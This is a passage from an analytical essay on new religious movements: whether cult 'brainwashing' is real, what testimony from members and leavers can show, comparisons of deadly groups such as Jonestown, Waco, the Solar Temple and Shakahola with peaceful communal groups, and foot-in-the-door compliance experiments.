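She then followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join. About 8 percent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 percent were still members two years later. Marc Galanter got very similar results in an American study of 104 potential converts.

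If the workshops could overpower anyone, most guests would have joined, and if the effects were irreversible, those who joined would have stayed. Since the guests had all attended the same sort of workshop, whether they joined probably depended partly on differences between them that existed beforehand. Weakness does not seem to have been one of these differences, since psychological tests reported in Barker's review found little sign that converts were more vulnerable than the general population. In her later work, Barker argues that many were attracted by the movement's religious teaching, which outsiders often ignored.

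The workshops may still have influenced their guests, and Barker did not claim otherwise. She thought both total control and completely free choice were unlikely explanations. Her percentages can't measure how strong the influence was, because she had no ordinary retreat to compare them with. If a normal church weekend gained one full-time volunteer from every 1,000 guests (an invented figure), a workshop that kept nearly 40 would look remarkably effective, even though more than 96 percent of its guests did not stay.

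High turnover also explains a dispute over membership numbers. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Unification Church members, the chair of FAIR, a group that campaigned against the movement, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, since most people who joined soon left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that both sides were more likely to count converts than leavers, because the movement wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted it to look dangerous.

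### Zablocki on the cost of leaving

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended the idea of brainwashing by applying it to what happens after people join a group. His theory, which he restates in a reply to a critic (Zablocki 2005), contains no hypotheses about recruitment. He assumes that charismatic groups attract people by ordinary means and tries to explain how some recruits become "deployable agents", members who go on obeying when nobody is watching. He describes a process that strips away the old identity, alternates harshness with affection, demands repeated confession and ends in a feeling of rebirth. He predicts that members who go through it will become readier to believe whatever the leader currently teaches and more dependent on the group for their self-respect. Leaving would then mean losing both their beliefs and their closest relationships.

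Zablocki proposes to measure exit cost by the smallest bribe that would persuade someone to leave. A member who would go for $1,000 has a lower exit cost than one who would refuse anything under $1,000,000. He admits that spiritual and emotional costs are hard to express in dollars. He also denies that his theory involves any loss of free will. A high exit cost constrains people but leaves the decision to them, much as a person may stay in a bad job because of the pension.

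Barker's figures neither refute nor support this theory. It concerns the minority who stay, and selective exit alone would leave a committed minority, who may simply have been happy. The main difficulty with Zablocki's measure is that a high price can't distinguish a member who feels trapped from one who loves the life. A contented nun might refuse a million dollars to leave her convent. A researcher would need to know whether the person had ever wanted to go. Zablocki also looks for panic at the thought of losing the group, which is more informative, although people can panic at losing something they love.

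A different part of his theory is easier to check against the historical record. Watching members uses up labour, so leaders gain from indoctrinating them only if

S > C

where S is what the group saves on surveillance and C is what the indoctrination costs. Take an invented group that needs 20 people to monitor the rest. If indoctrination occupies eight people full time and cuts the number of monitors to five, then S = 15 and C = 8, and the group comes out ahead. Where the process works, surveillance should therefore fall.

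Supervision at Heaven's Gate loosened over the years, which fits this prediction, though the departure of less committed members could also explain the change. Jonestown does not fit, because its leaders were still watching residents closely in 1978. Either the methods had not produced deployable agents or Jones did not trust the agents they had produced. Mass death can evidently occur in a community whose leaders still expect disobedience.

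Dick Anthony argued that Zablocki's theory was pseudoscience and a disguised return to the claim that members lose their free will. Zablocki split the critique into 98 statements and concluded that none was at once a genuine challenge, relevant and correct. He was not a neutral judge of criticism of his own theory, but he is right that exit costs can rise without any loss of free will. The harder problem is that properly testing most of his 12 hypotheses would require measuring the same members before and after the process, which a closed group has little reason to allow.

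People who grew up in a group offer a partial test, because they never chose to join and have more to lose by leaving. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) describes interviews by Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn with former members who were raised in such groups. These members found it much harder than their parents' generation did to leave and build new lives, and many put off leaving to avoid a break with their parents. Yet Barker reports that a large majority of the first children raised in the Unification Church have left it. In that movement at least, the difficulty of leaving seems to have delayed departures more than it prevented them.

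### How leaving, loyalty and hindsight change the story

Much of the evidence for brainwashing came from former members, whose accounts varied with how they had left. Barker's review cites several studies in which people who left voluntarily condemned their old groups much less than people who had been through deprogramming. Deprogrammers taught their captives that the group had controlled their minds, which could explain the gap. But the two sets of leavers may also have had different experiences before they left, so the gap alone can't show whose account is more accurate. Memory also distorts people's accounts of how they joined or left, which become more selective over the years.

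Audiences also reward some stories over others. Barker attended a FAIR meeting at which four former members described their time in new religions. Relatives in the audience pressed them to say how the groups had manipulated them. The speakers answered that the ideas and the members' enthusiasm had attracted them, and that they had later become disillusioned or wanted to move on. A woman shouted, "We don't want to hear this." A leaver who wanted sympathy from that audience would have quickly learned to describe manipulation.

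None of this justifies preferring the word of current members. Kent and Swanson (2017) tested the sociologist Bryan Wilson's dismissal of leavers' testimony by examining two court cases that set leavers against members. They found that most of the leavers' information was credible and that current members often lied. Two lawsuits can't show how often this happens, and people under legal attack have unusual reasons to lie, but the cases are enough to refute a general rule that leavers are less reliable than current members.

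Loyal survivors have a different reason to shape their accounts. If their friends died for the cause, admitting that it was false means admitting that those friends died for nothing. Survivors who were elsewhere on the last day never faced the decision, so when they say that everyone chose freely, they are partly guessing what other people were thinking.

Knowing how a group ended affects even people who were never in it. Opponents of cults did not write about Peoples Temple before November 1978. Afterwards, Barker recalls, it was hard to find an issue of their newsletters that did not mention it. In January 1979 Albert Gollin asked residents of Washington, DC, for their opinion of several religious movements, one of which he had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented one, and more than a quarter viewed it unfavourably. After Jonestown, anyone who left a new religion could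 see it as an example of what they had escaped, even if nothing in their own group resembled it.

Testimony from members and leavers is more reliable about what happened than about why. A former member can say whether leaders read her letters or forbade her to see her sister, but her claim that the group controlled her mind is a theory, possibly one she learned after leaving. Testimony is also more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a bitter leaver says she joined freely or a loyal member admits reporting a friend.

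### The Victorian inquiry of 2025–26

The largest recent collection of testimony comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where a parliamentary committee investigated cults and "organised fringe groups". The Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups* summarises 317 answers to an anonymous questionnaire in 2025. About 80 percent of respondents described their own experience, and most of the others described the experience of someone close to them.

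| What respondents said occurred in the group | Share |
|---|---|
| "Mind control techniques or indoctrination" | 82.0% |
| Pressure to stay, or fear of punishment for leaving | 81.7% |
| Isolation from family and friends | 77.9% |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 55.5% |
| Physical violence or sexual abuse | 32.2% |
| Sleep deprivation | 20.8% |

These percentages don't measure how common coercion is in religious groups, or even in strict ones. People with bad experiences had the most reason to respond, and every option they could tick except "Other" was a harm. The top row, "mind control", is the least informative because it is an explanation of behaviour rather than something a person can observe, such as surveillance. Still, the wide spread of percentages suggests that respondents did not tick everything.

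Most of those who reported pressure to stay said it came mainly from the threat of expulsion followed by shunning, in which even parents and children cut off contact. That supports Zablocki's emphasis on exit, but not necessarily his account of brainwashing, because the threat of losing family makes leaving harder whether or not the group has changed a member's beliefs. Most respondents (63.4 percent) had become involved through family connections, so recruitment by strangers was less typical than the stereotype suggests.

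The Parliament of Victoria committee's final report, *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), also drew on 291 submissions and eight days of hearings. It recommends a new criminal offence of group-based coercion, defined by behaviour rather than belief, under which consent obtained through coercion would be no defence. The committee found that involvement deepens gradually and that "no single step appears extreme in isolation". This resembles norm escalation, but a newcomer's life can become steadily more extreme even in a group whose rules have not changed for fifty years, if the group reveals those rules one at a time. The committee also treats the gradual approach as a deliberate strategy, which ordinary members' testimony can rarely establish because they were seldom present when leaders made plans.

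Professionals seem to notice gradual change less. In *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse*, a 2026 survey of Italian psychologists, 193 respondents described in their own words how abusive groups operate. Half mentioned manipulation or persuasion, 39 percent isolation, and only 9 percent gradual recruitment. The survey measures what psychologists expect to find, so it can't confirm that groups behave this way.

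### Which claims about control of information hold up

Barker's figures contradict the strongest claim, that a group can make people join by controlling what they hear, and Zablocki does not defend it. Members can also be familiar with the outside world, as the web designers in Heaven's Gate were.

Researchers on both sides of the dispute support a narrower claim, that a group can make it unsafe for members to tell anyone about their doubts. While Barker was living in Unification Church centres, members could talk to her in ways they could hardly talk to anyone else, because they regarded outsiders as satanic and fellow members might feel obliged to report doubts to the leaders. Lalich describes similar conditions in Heaven's Gate, where members monitored one another and certain topics were off limits. Barker rejected the brainwashing theory and Lalich stresses how far groups constrain their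 members, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone. The claim requires no assumption about free will and is compatible with large numbers of people leaving. It also explains how members who read a newspaper every day can still not know that those they live with share their doubts.

Both sides also describe groups that teach members to distrust outsiders before hearing them. A group has less need to censor critics if its members already regard them as agents of Satan or of the Luciferians. Opponents can reinforce this distrust. Barker found that many people whom deprogrammers had kidnapped returned to their movement more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents, who had given them good reason to believe the movement's warnings.

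Neither kind of control is enough to make a group deadly. Barker saw both in the Unification Church, which has never carried out a mass suicide or mass murder.

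## Comparisons between violent and peaceful groups

The Unification Church is one of thousands of new religions that have never killed on a large scale. Harold Turner, a scholar of new religious movements, estimated that there were around 10,000 among the tribal peoples of Africa, Asia, the Americas and the Pacific, and industrial countries have thousands more. Scholars of religious violence repeatedly study the same five groups: Peoples Temple, Aum Shinrikyo, Heaven's Gate, the Branch Davidians and the Order of the Solar Temple. The groups involved in the deaths in Uganda in 2000 and in Kenya's Shakahola forest bring the total to seven. Less-studied cases, such as Odaeyang, a South Korean group in which 32 people died in 1987, might bring it to a dozen or two.

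These figures give only a rough rate. Twelve deadly groups out of 10,000 would be about one in 830, and 20 out of 3,000 would be one in 150. Both totals include many groups that ask for little more than attendance. Nobody has counted only the high-demand groups with a living charismatic leader, which are the most relevant here. If they make up a tenth of the 10,000 and include all twelve deadly groups, the rate rises to 1.2 percent. Almost 99 percent would still have avoided mass killing, though not necessarily all violence. For example, followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh poisoned about 750 people in Oregon in 1984, but they don't appear in a count of deaths because everyone survived.

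### How studying only disasters misleads

Studying only the deadly groups makes common features such as a charismatic leader look dangerous, and it can also put the suspected causes in the wrong order. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Feature | Violent groups with it (of 10) | Peaceful groups with it (of 5,000) | Share of groups with the feature that turned violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charismatic leader | 10 | 4,000 | 0.25% |
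| Leaders punish people who try to leave | 6 | 50 | 10.7% |

All ten violent groups had a charismatic leader, but groups with one were hardly more likely to turn violent than groups in general (0.2 percent). Punishing members who leave is a far better warning sign, although four of the ten violent groups did not do this. About nine in ten groups that punish leavers stay peaceful, so raiding all of them would mostly target people who would never have killed anyone.

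No real data set allows this calculation. Researchers have instead compared a few violent groups with one another, and occasionally with similar peaceful groups.

### Hostile outsiders

In a 1995 essay, Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony divided the suspected causes of "volatility" in marginal religious movements into external and internal ones. The external causes include stigma, harassment and persecution. The internal causes include the expectation of an imminent catastrophe, a worldview that divides people into the wholly good and the wholly evil, and charismatic leadership. The list is useful, but it doesn't weight the causes, and almost any disaster will involve several of each kind.

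John R. Hall's account of how violence develops is easier to test. He based it on Jonestown and, with Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh, extended it to later cases in *Apocalypse Observed* (2000). It begins with a tightly knit group that expects a catastrophe and maintains strong social boundaries. Former members and relatives organise against the group and give reporters a story of captivity and looming disaster. Officials then act on that story, and their intervention confirms the leader's predictions.

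The Branch Davidians fit this sequence closely. They were an offshoot of the Seventh-day Adventists and lived at Mount Carmel, near Waco, Texas. In 1989 their leader, David Koresh, taught that only he could have wives, including other men's, and that the other men must be celibate. Marc Breault, a member who left that year, spent the next few years warning reporters and officials about Koresh. Some of the accusations were true, including that Koresh had sex with underage girls. On 27 February 1993 the local newspaper began a series based partly on former members' accounts. The next day federal agents raided Mount Carmel to search for illegal weapons, and four agents and six Branch Davidians died in the gunfight.

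A 51-day siege followed. Thirty-five people came out during it, so leaving was still possible. On 19 April the FBI sent in tanks to end the siege. Fire destroyed the building, and by Wessinger's count 51 adults and 23 children died. A government-appointed special counsel later concluded that Branch Davidians had started the fires, but some survivors dispute this.

Hall's sequence does not fit the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a breakaway Catholic community at Kanungu in south-western Uganda. The movement had registered with the government, was on good terms with local officials, and faced no campaign by relatives or reporters. Its leaders had taught that the world would end at the close of 1999. On 17 March 2000 several hundred members, including many children, died in a fire in their church. The police then found hundreds more bodies buried at the movement's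 other properties.

A common explanation for the deaths at Kanungu is that members asked for their property back after the prophecy failed, and the leaders killed them to hide the fraud. The evidence for this is weak because nearly everyone present died, nobody stood trial, and investigators never established whether the leaders died too. The anthropologist Richard Vokes has questioned whether the people in the graves were murdered. Kanungu is therefore good evidence that a group can end in mass death without organised opponents, though what led to the deaths remains unclear.

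### Assaulted, fragile and revolutionary groups

Wessinger divides violent groups into three kinds. Law enforcement agents attack "assaulted" groups because they consider them dangerous. "Fragile" groups start the violence themselves, because of internal weaknesses combined with opposition from the surrounding culture. "Revolutionary" movements have a theology that calls for violence. She classifies the Branch Davidians as assaulted and Jonestown as fragile. Under this scheme, whether internal or external causes matter more depends on the kind of group.

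The categories are less useful for prediction. Officials can't know that a group is fragile until it breaks down, and whether it becomes an assaulted group depends on the officials' own decisions. A group can also belong to more than one category. The Branch Davidians did not start the conflict by attacking a government building, but if the special counsel was right about the fires, some of them contributed to how it ended.

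Wessinger had one chance to apply her ideas before the outcome was known. In 1996 she and other scholars advised the FBI while the Freemen, armed opponents of the US government, were holding out on a ranch in Montana. She offered the FBI the theory about persecution and a failing ultimate goal that she later applied to Heaven's Gate. The FBI kept its distance and negotiated, and the standoff ended after 81 days without any deaths. The result fits the theory, but nobody knows whether a more aggressive approach would have led to deaths. Surrender may also have been easier for the Freemen than for a religious commune, since many of them were defending property and legal claims rather than a prophet.

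### Chances to back down

The sociologist David Bromley tried to explain why most quarrels between religious groups and their neighbours never get as far as a siege. He divides the route to a "dramatic denouement", his term for a final and often violent confrontation, into stages:

- Latent tension: the group and the wider society disagree on basic matters but mostly leave each other alone.
- Nascent conflict: each side begins to see the other as a problem, though not yet an organised enemy.
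- Intensified conflict: opponents mobilise, the group becomes more radical, and each side treats the other as dangerous.
- Dramatic denouement: at least one side decides that it can't go on existing as it is while the other remains, and chooses either battle or exodus.

Exodus here can mean emigration or collective suicide. At every stage before the denouement, either side can accommodate the other or retreat. That would explain the low base rate even if peaceful groups have no special traits. If, to use an invented figure, one conflict in five passed from each stage to the next, then of 1,000 groups in latent tension, 200 would reach nascent conflict, 40 intensified conflict and eight a denouement.

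The stages describe Waco well, and they fit Jonestown from 1977 onwards. They fit Heaven's Gate poorly, because nobody was fighting the group when its members decided to kill themselves. Kanungu also seems to have skipped the middle stages. The stages could still apply if these groups escalated against imagined enemies, but they would then no longer describe interaction between two sides, and the explanation would have to come from inside the group.

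### Leaders defending a threatened charisma

The sociologist Lorne Dawson offers such an explanation in a 2002 essay on crises of charismatic legitimacy. He starts from Weber's point that charismatic authority needs constant proof, and lists four problems a charismatic leader has to manage. The leader must maintain a persona, which can be damaged by too much or too little contact with followers. He must moderate followers' identification with him, since those who identify too strongly may become devoted to a degree that harms everyone involved. He must deal with the growth of rules and offices, which limit his freedom. And he must keep producing new successes.

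In Dawson's account, violence becomes more likely when a leader handles these problems badly. A leader who feels his authority slipping may raise his demands, change the doctrine without warning, move the group somewhere more remote, test loyalty or denounce an enemy. Each of these can restore his position for a while, but it also drives out moderate members and leaves him dependent on people who expect more of the same, so the next crisis starts from a more extreme position. This account includes a motive for escalating the group's norms, which theories about outside pressure mostly lack.

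The Solar Temple fits Dawson's account better than any other case outside the three main ones. Joseph Di Mambro and Luc Jouret founded it in Geneva in 1984, and it attracted prosperous members in Switzerland, France and Quebec. Di Mambro used lights and hidden equipment to stage apparitions at ceremonies. By the early 1990s, his son and a member who had worked on the effects were telling others about the trickery. Some followers wanted their money back, and Di Mambro was seriously ill. The leaders taught that members could make a "transit" to the star Sirius by dying. In October 1994, 53 people died in Switzerland and Quebec. Many were murdered, including a couple and their baby whom members killed on Di Mambro's orders.

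The group also faced outside pressure, and its farewell letters complained of persecution. This pressure amounted to some hostile publicity and a minor weapons case against Jouret in Quebec, which was much less than the Branch Davidians faced and far less serious than the group's internal crisis.

The later deaths are harder for Dawson to explain, because no leader was left to protect his authority. Both founders died in 1994, but 16 more people, three of them children, died in France in December 1995, and five more died in Quebec in March 1997. In the Quebec case, a couple had included their three teenage children in the plan. After a first attempt failed, the children told their parents that they wanted to live, and the parents let them go. By then the group's remaining members were a family and a few friends. Refusing probably would not have saved the children in 1994, since Di Mambro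 had people killed for much less.

French prosecutors brought only one person to trial over the Solar Temple deaths, the conductor Michel Tabachnik. He had written some of the group's esoteric texts, but courts found no proof that he had conspired to kill, and acquitted him in 2001 and again in 2006.

### Shakahola

Paul Mackenzie, a Kenyan preacher, founded the Good News International Church in 2003 and taught his followers to reject schools and hospitals. The authorities arrested him several times. In 2019 he closed the church and moved to Shakahola, a remote forest near the coast, where followers bought plots from him. In April 2023 the police found starving people and shallow graves there, and investigators eventually recovered more than 400 bodies.

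In October 2026, judges found Mackenzie guilty of 191 murders, according to CBS News' *Starvation cult leader found guilty of murder of 190 children, 1 adult*, and in November he received a 200-year sentence. Three more convictions followed in the last week of November. A children's court found him guilty of assault and cruelty to children but acquitted him of child torture. A magistrate convicted him on all five counts in a terrorism case over teachings that encouraged followers to fast to death, according to allAfrica's *Mackenzie, Spouse, Second-in-Command Convicted On All Five Counts in Shakahola Terrorism Case* (2026). His wife and his deputy were also among those convicted. On 27 November, a court in Mombasa found him guilty of the manslaughter of 123 other followers.

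The murder and manslaughter cases concern different victims, so courts have held Mackenzie responsible for 314 deaths. Inquisitr's *Kenyan court convicts Paul Mackenzie of manslaughter in 123 deaths* (2026) quotes the judgment that he set "the order in which people were to die". Prosecutors said the order was children, then women, then men, with Mackenzie last, according to The New Statesman's *Paul Mackenzie convicted of manslaughter of 123 Shakahola followers* (2026). He denies forcing anyone to fast, and his lawyer plans to challenge the manslaughter conviction. The Standard's *Mackenzie guilty of 123 manslaughter deaths* reports that the manslaughter court acquitted 60 other defendants on all counts and that prosecutors have signalled an appeal.

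Shakahola differs from Jonestown because starvation is slow. The manslaughter case covers deaths from January 2021 to September 2023, and a person who was fasting had days or weeks to change their mind. A burst of collective emotion can't explain deaths spread over so long a time. Someone had to keep food from hungry children day after day, and according to the verdicts, Mackenzie and a small circle directed this.

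The case supports parts of several theories. Arrests and hostile publicity came before the move to the forest, so Mackenzie had real conflicts with the state to preach about. But Shakahola was not under siege, and the state's failure there was closer to neglect. Police had arrested Mackenzie over the deaths of two children weeks before the discovery, and a court had released him on bail. Dawson's theory is hard to judge without evidence from the full trial record of how secure Mackenzie felt among his followers.

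In 2025, two years after Mackenzie's arrest, investigators found more graves at Kwa Binzaro, a settlement near the forest, and exhumed more than 30 bodies. Prosecutors accused him of directing those deaths from custody. If he did, imprisoning a leader does not end his authority unless it also cuts off his communications. Otherwise, the practice continued without his leadership, as it did in the Solar Temple.

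### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small, loosely connected group around Jack "Ziz" LaSota, an American computer engineer. They came out of the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear reasoning and the danger advanced AI might pose to humanity. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes them as highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. LaSota's lawyers say that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies having formed a cult.

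Six deaths are linked to the group. Public reports from late 2026 show no convictions for any of the killings, so prosecutors' allegations need to be kept separate from the few undisputed facts.

| Event | Undisputed | Alleged or awaiting trial |
|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, California, November 2022 | Curtis Lind, a landlord, suffered severe stab wounds and shot two people, killing Emma Borhanian | That associates of the group attacked him first; a trial is due in January 2027 |
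| Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at home | That their daughter Michelle arranged their deaths; she denies it |
| Vallejo, 17 January 2025 | Someone stabbed Lind to death | That an associate of the group killed him to stop him from testifying |
| Coventry, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt died in a shoot-out | That Bauckholt's companion fired at the agents; the companion has pleaded not guilty to murder |

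Much about the Pennsylvania case remains unresolved. Prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murder in June 2026. The district attorney was "very certain" that she was in the house but admitted that he did not know who her co-conspirators were or whether she had fired the gun (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. LaSota faces gun charges in Maryland, not a murder charge, and will represent herself in the federal case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

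If the main allegations are true, a group can turn violent with only a few members, no compound and no agreed leader. One killing would also have led to another, since the dispute with Lind began over unpaid rent and his evidence about the first attack would have been the motive for his murder. Aum's leaders had killed Taguchi for a similar reason. The outsiders involved would have been ordinary creditors and witnesses, not persecutors.

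Commentators have also blamed the group's ideas, especially its reading of timeless decision theory, which concerns how to choose when other people can predict one's choices. Members reportedly took it to mean that one should never give in to threats, because others have less reason to threaten someone who is known never to yield. Applying that rule to every quarrel would rule out backing down, which Bromley's stages require for peace. But thousands of people have read about the same theory on the same forums without hurting anyone. The ideas may have mattered for people already cut off from friends who would have challenged their thinking, but nobody has shown that they did.

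### When prophecy failed and nobody died

Chen Tao was one of two groups in the 1990s that looked dangerous by most of these theories. It was a Taiwanese group of about 150 people that had moved to Garland, Texas. Its leader, Hon-Ming Chen, announced that God would appear on television on 25 March 1998 and in person six days later. The first date fell a year after the deaths in Heaven's Gate, and reporters gathered in case of another mass suicide. When the broadcast did not come, Chen told the reporters that they could regard his preaching as nonsense. He had offered to let people stone or crucify him if the prophecy failed, but nobody did. Many followers went home to Taiwan, and a smaller group moved with him to New York State.

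Chen's failure was extremely public, so on Dawson's account his authority was in acute danger. He responded by lowering his claims, which cost him most of his followers. Outsiders also behaved differently. Wessinger credits accurate, unsensational coverage by the religion reporter of the *Dallas Morning News* with helping the episode end peacefully. Local police kept in touch with the group and did not confront it. Because both the group and the outsiders stayed calm, we can't tell from this case whose behavior mattered more.

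The Church Universal and Triumphant is a harder test of what separates violent groups from peaceful ones, because it had weapons, a remote headquarters and a leader who claimed to receive messages from heavenly masters. Elizabeth Clare Prophet warned of a possible Soviet nuclear attack, and her followers built large underground shelters on and around the church's ranch in Montana. Her husband and another member went to prison for buying guns illegally. In March 1990 thousands of people gathered in the area, and many spent a night in the shelters. No attack came, and they left in the morning.

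Prophet treated the night partly as a drill and credited prayer with averting war. Many members left, some of them in debt. In the following years the church settled a dispute with the tax authorities, agreed to give up its weapons and hired a professional manager. In Bromley's terms, both sides accommodated each other at a stage where the two sides at Waco did not. The content of the doctrine also mattered. Church members entered the shelters to survive a catastrophe, so when none came they were embarrassed but alive and free to go home. The final version of Heaven's Gate's doctrine required members to die in order to board a spacecraft, so those who acted on it could not discover that it was false and leave.

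These cases show that a failed prophecy, a charismatic leader and even a store of guns are not enough to cause mass violence. They also suggest adding to Dawson's theory that a threatened leader can retreat as well as escalate, and that retreat is easier when he has not yet committed a serious crime and followers who leave cannot do him great harm. Chen lost money, members and dignity, but the people who left knew nothing that could send him to prison.

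### Elections, fixed rules and visitors

Few new religions demand as much of their members as Hutterite colonies and monasteries do. The Hutterites are a Christian group that dates from the 1520s and now has some 500 farming colonies in North America. They own almost everything in common, dress alike and limit contact with the outside world. When a colony needs a minister, the baptised men vote on candidates, and the final choice is made by lot. A new minister serves a trial period before ordination. A colony that grows to about 150 people splits in two, so no minister gains a large following.

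The Hutterites have faced worse persecution than most new religions. In 1918 two brothers from the group died after the US army imprisoned them for refusing military service. Mobs harassed the colonies, and most of the colonies moved to Canada. The move was an exodus in Bromley's sense, and the Hutterites did not take revenge. Persecution by itself evidently does not make a closed group violent, at least when its doctrine forbids violence and it has somewhere to go.

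Doctrine and origins do not fully explain the difference either. The Hutterites, one of the most peaceful communal societies known, belong to the Anabaptists, who baptise adults rather than infants. In 1534 other Anabaptists, under the same persecution, seized the German city of Münster, where Jan van Leiden, a young prophet, made himself king, introduced polygamy and had opponents executed. Münster had a prophet who received new revelations, whereas the Hutterites settled early on fixed ordinances that no minister could alter alone.

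The Rule of Saint Benedict, the sixth-century code that many Catholic monasteries still follow, demands prompt obedience and forbids monks to own property. But it also binds the abbot. The monks elect him, and he must consult the whole community on important matters. If they choose an abbot who shares their vices, the local bishop and neighbouring abbots are to remove him. A newcomer hears the entire Rule read aloud three times in his first year and may leave after each reading. Even after he takes vows, the monastery keeps his old clothes in case he leaves. Other orders added safeguards, such as the Cistercians' regular inspections by visiting abbots and the Dominicans' fixed terms for elected priors.

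Peaceful groups can also cause harm. Catholic orders concealed the sexual and physical abuse of children for decades, often because the outside authority preferred to protect the institution. The safeguards seem to have worked better against a leader's extreme new demands than against abuse that everyone in charge wanted to hide.

| Group | Members help choose the leader | Rules bind the leader | Higher religious authority | Leaving is easy |
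|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutterite colony | Yes, by vote and lot | Yes | Yes | No: leavers get no share of the property |
| Benedictine monastery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before final vows |
| Church Universal and Triumphant, 1990 | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Chen Tao, 1998 | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Peoples Temple, 1978 | No | No | In name only | No |
| Heaven's Gate, 1997 | No | No | No | Physically, yes |

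How easily members can leave distinguishes the peaceful groups from the violent ones less well than one might expect. Hutterites who leave lose their home and livelihood, while members of Heaven's Gate were physically free to go. Limits on the leader are a better guide, since neither of the two violent groups in the table had any that worked. Peoples Temple belonged to a national denomination, the Disciples of Christ, but the denomination gave congregations almost complete independence and had no practical means of removing Jones. Two of the four peaceful groups also lacked working limits, so such limits can't be necessary for peace. Perhaps they make dangerous escalation less likely to start, and without them, whether it stops depends on the leader's character.

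Age also complicates these comparisons. Hutterites and Benedictines have had centuries to develop these rules, while communities that destroyed themselves early are missing from the comparison. Stable government may have kept the surviving groups peaceful, but it may also have developed because they were peaceful enough to last. Most new religions still have a living founder, so comparing Jonestown with a monastery partly means comparing a first generation with a fiftieth.

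### Costly rules and long life

Studies of nineteenth-century American communes avoid part of that problem, because they compare groups that all began at about the same time. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied 30 communes founded between 1780 and 1860. She called the nine that lasted at least 25 years successful and the other 21 unsuccessful, and looked for practices that distinguished them. Her *Commitment and Community* (1972) groups these practices into six commitment mechanisms:

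- Sacrifice: members give up something they enjoy, such as alcohol or sex.
- Investment: they hand over money and property that they can't get back.
- Renunciation: they loosen ties to outsiders, and often to spouses and children.
- Communion: they share work, meals and rituals.
- Mortification: they confess faults and accept criticism, so that their self-respect comes to depend on the group.
- Transcendence: they feel part of something greater, often through a leader or an ideology.

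The successful communes, including the Shakers and the Oneida Community, used more of these mechanisms than the unsuccessful ones. However, most of the successful communes Kanter studied were religious, so religion rather than these mechanisms may have held them together.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, could test that objection because they had data on more communes. They collected historical records of the rules and rituals that 83 communes imposed on their members, using the theory that religious demands are costly signals of commitment. Everyone in a commune gains from the common work, but each person is tempted to leave it to others. Demanding rules can keep idlers out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commune life is worth 10 to a committed member and 4 to someone who means to do little work. If the rules impose a burden of 6 on each person, the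 committed member gains 4 and the idler loses 2, so only the committed member joins. A burden below 4 would let both in, and a burden above 10 would keep everyone out.

Communes with more demanding rules lasted longer, but only if they were religious. Secular communes that required members to give up meat or alcohol lasted no longer than those that didn't. Sosis and Bressler's signalling theory does not by itself explain this difference, since a demanding rule should deter idlers whatever its justification. Members of secular communes may judge a rule by its results and argue when it brings none, whereas nobody can check whether celibacy pleases God. If so, religious rules last because members can't test the reasons for them. Applewhite's followers similarly kept believing a doctrine they couldn't test.

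The data show an association between rules and survival, but longer survival could also lead to more recorded rules. A commune that survived for decades had more time to adopt rules and left more documents in which historians could find them.

Neither study measured violence, and a group's longevity doesn't show whether it is dangerous or safe. The Shakers required celibacy, confession and common property, and they have lasted since the eighteenth century without killing anyone. Peoples Temple used all six of Kanter's mechanisms and fell about two years short of her 25-year threshold. The mechanisms help explain why people stay and work together, which a group needs both to run a farm and to carry out an atrocity. A measure of longevity would put a commune that broke up over its debts in the same category as one whose members all died, because both ended.

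## Laboratory experiments on obedience, dissonance and small steps

The commune records can't show whether sacrifice makes members loyal or whether loyal people accept more sacrifice. An experimenter can separate the two by deciding at random who makes the sacrifice. Since the late 1950s, psychologists have used this method to test several possible steps in norm escalation: agreeing to a large request after a small one, harming someone on orders, suffering to join a group, and sticking with a failing plan. Most of the classic experiments were small, and later researchers have cast doubt on some of them by repeating them or examining the original files.

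### Small requests before large ones

The "foot-in-the-door" effect means that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested it in California in 1966. They telephoned housewives and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing everything in the cupboards. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of the 36 women who had received no earlier call.

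In a second experiment, they asked householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17 percent of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Even an earlier request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful raised the figure to nearly half.

Macmillan's textbook chapter *14.3 Effects of Others' Requests* suggests that a first request may create trust in the person asking or commitment to a cause. Neither fully explains the result about the signs, because a different person from a different organisation made the second request, and the petition had nothing to do with driving. Freedman and Fraser thought that people who had agreed once began to see themselves as people who do such things.

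Later studies found a much smaller effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the research in 1983 and found that nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. Other meta-analyses put the average correlation between 0.1 and 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds roughly to a rise in agreement from 42 to 58 percent, far less than the jump from 17 to 76 percent.

A small effect could still matter over many steps. In an invented example, a group makes ten demands in turn, and anyone who refuses one leaves. If 90 percent accept each demand, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, will accept all ten. If accepting the first demand raises the rate to 95 percent for each of the other nine, 0.9 × 0.95⁹, or about 57 percent, will accept all ten. However, Freedman and Fraser tested only two requests, both harmless, and householders could refuse without penalty. The experiments therefore show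 that small steps can increase compliance without threats, but not how much people will eventually accept.

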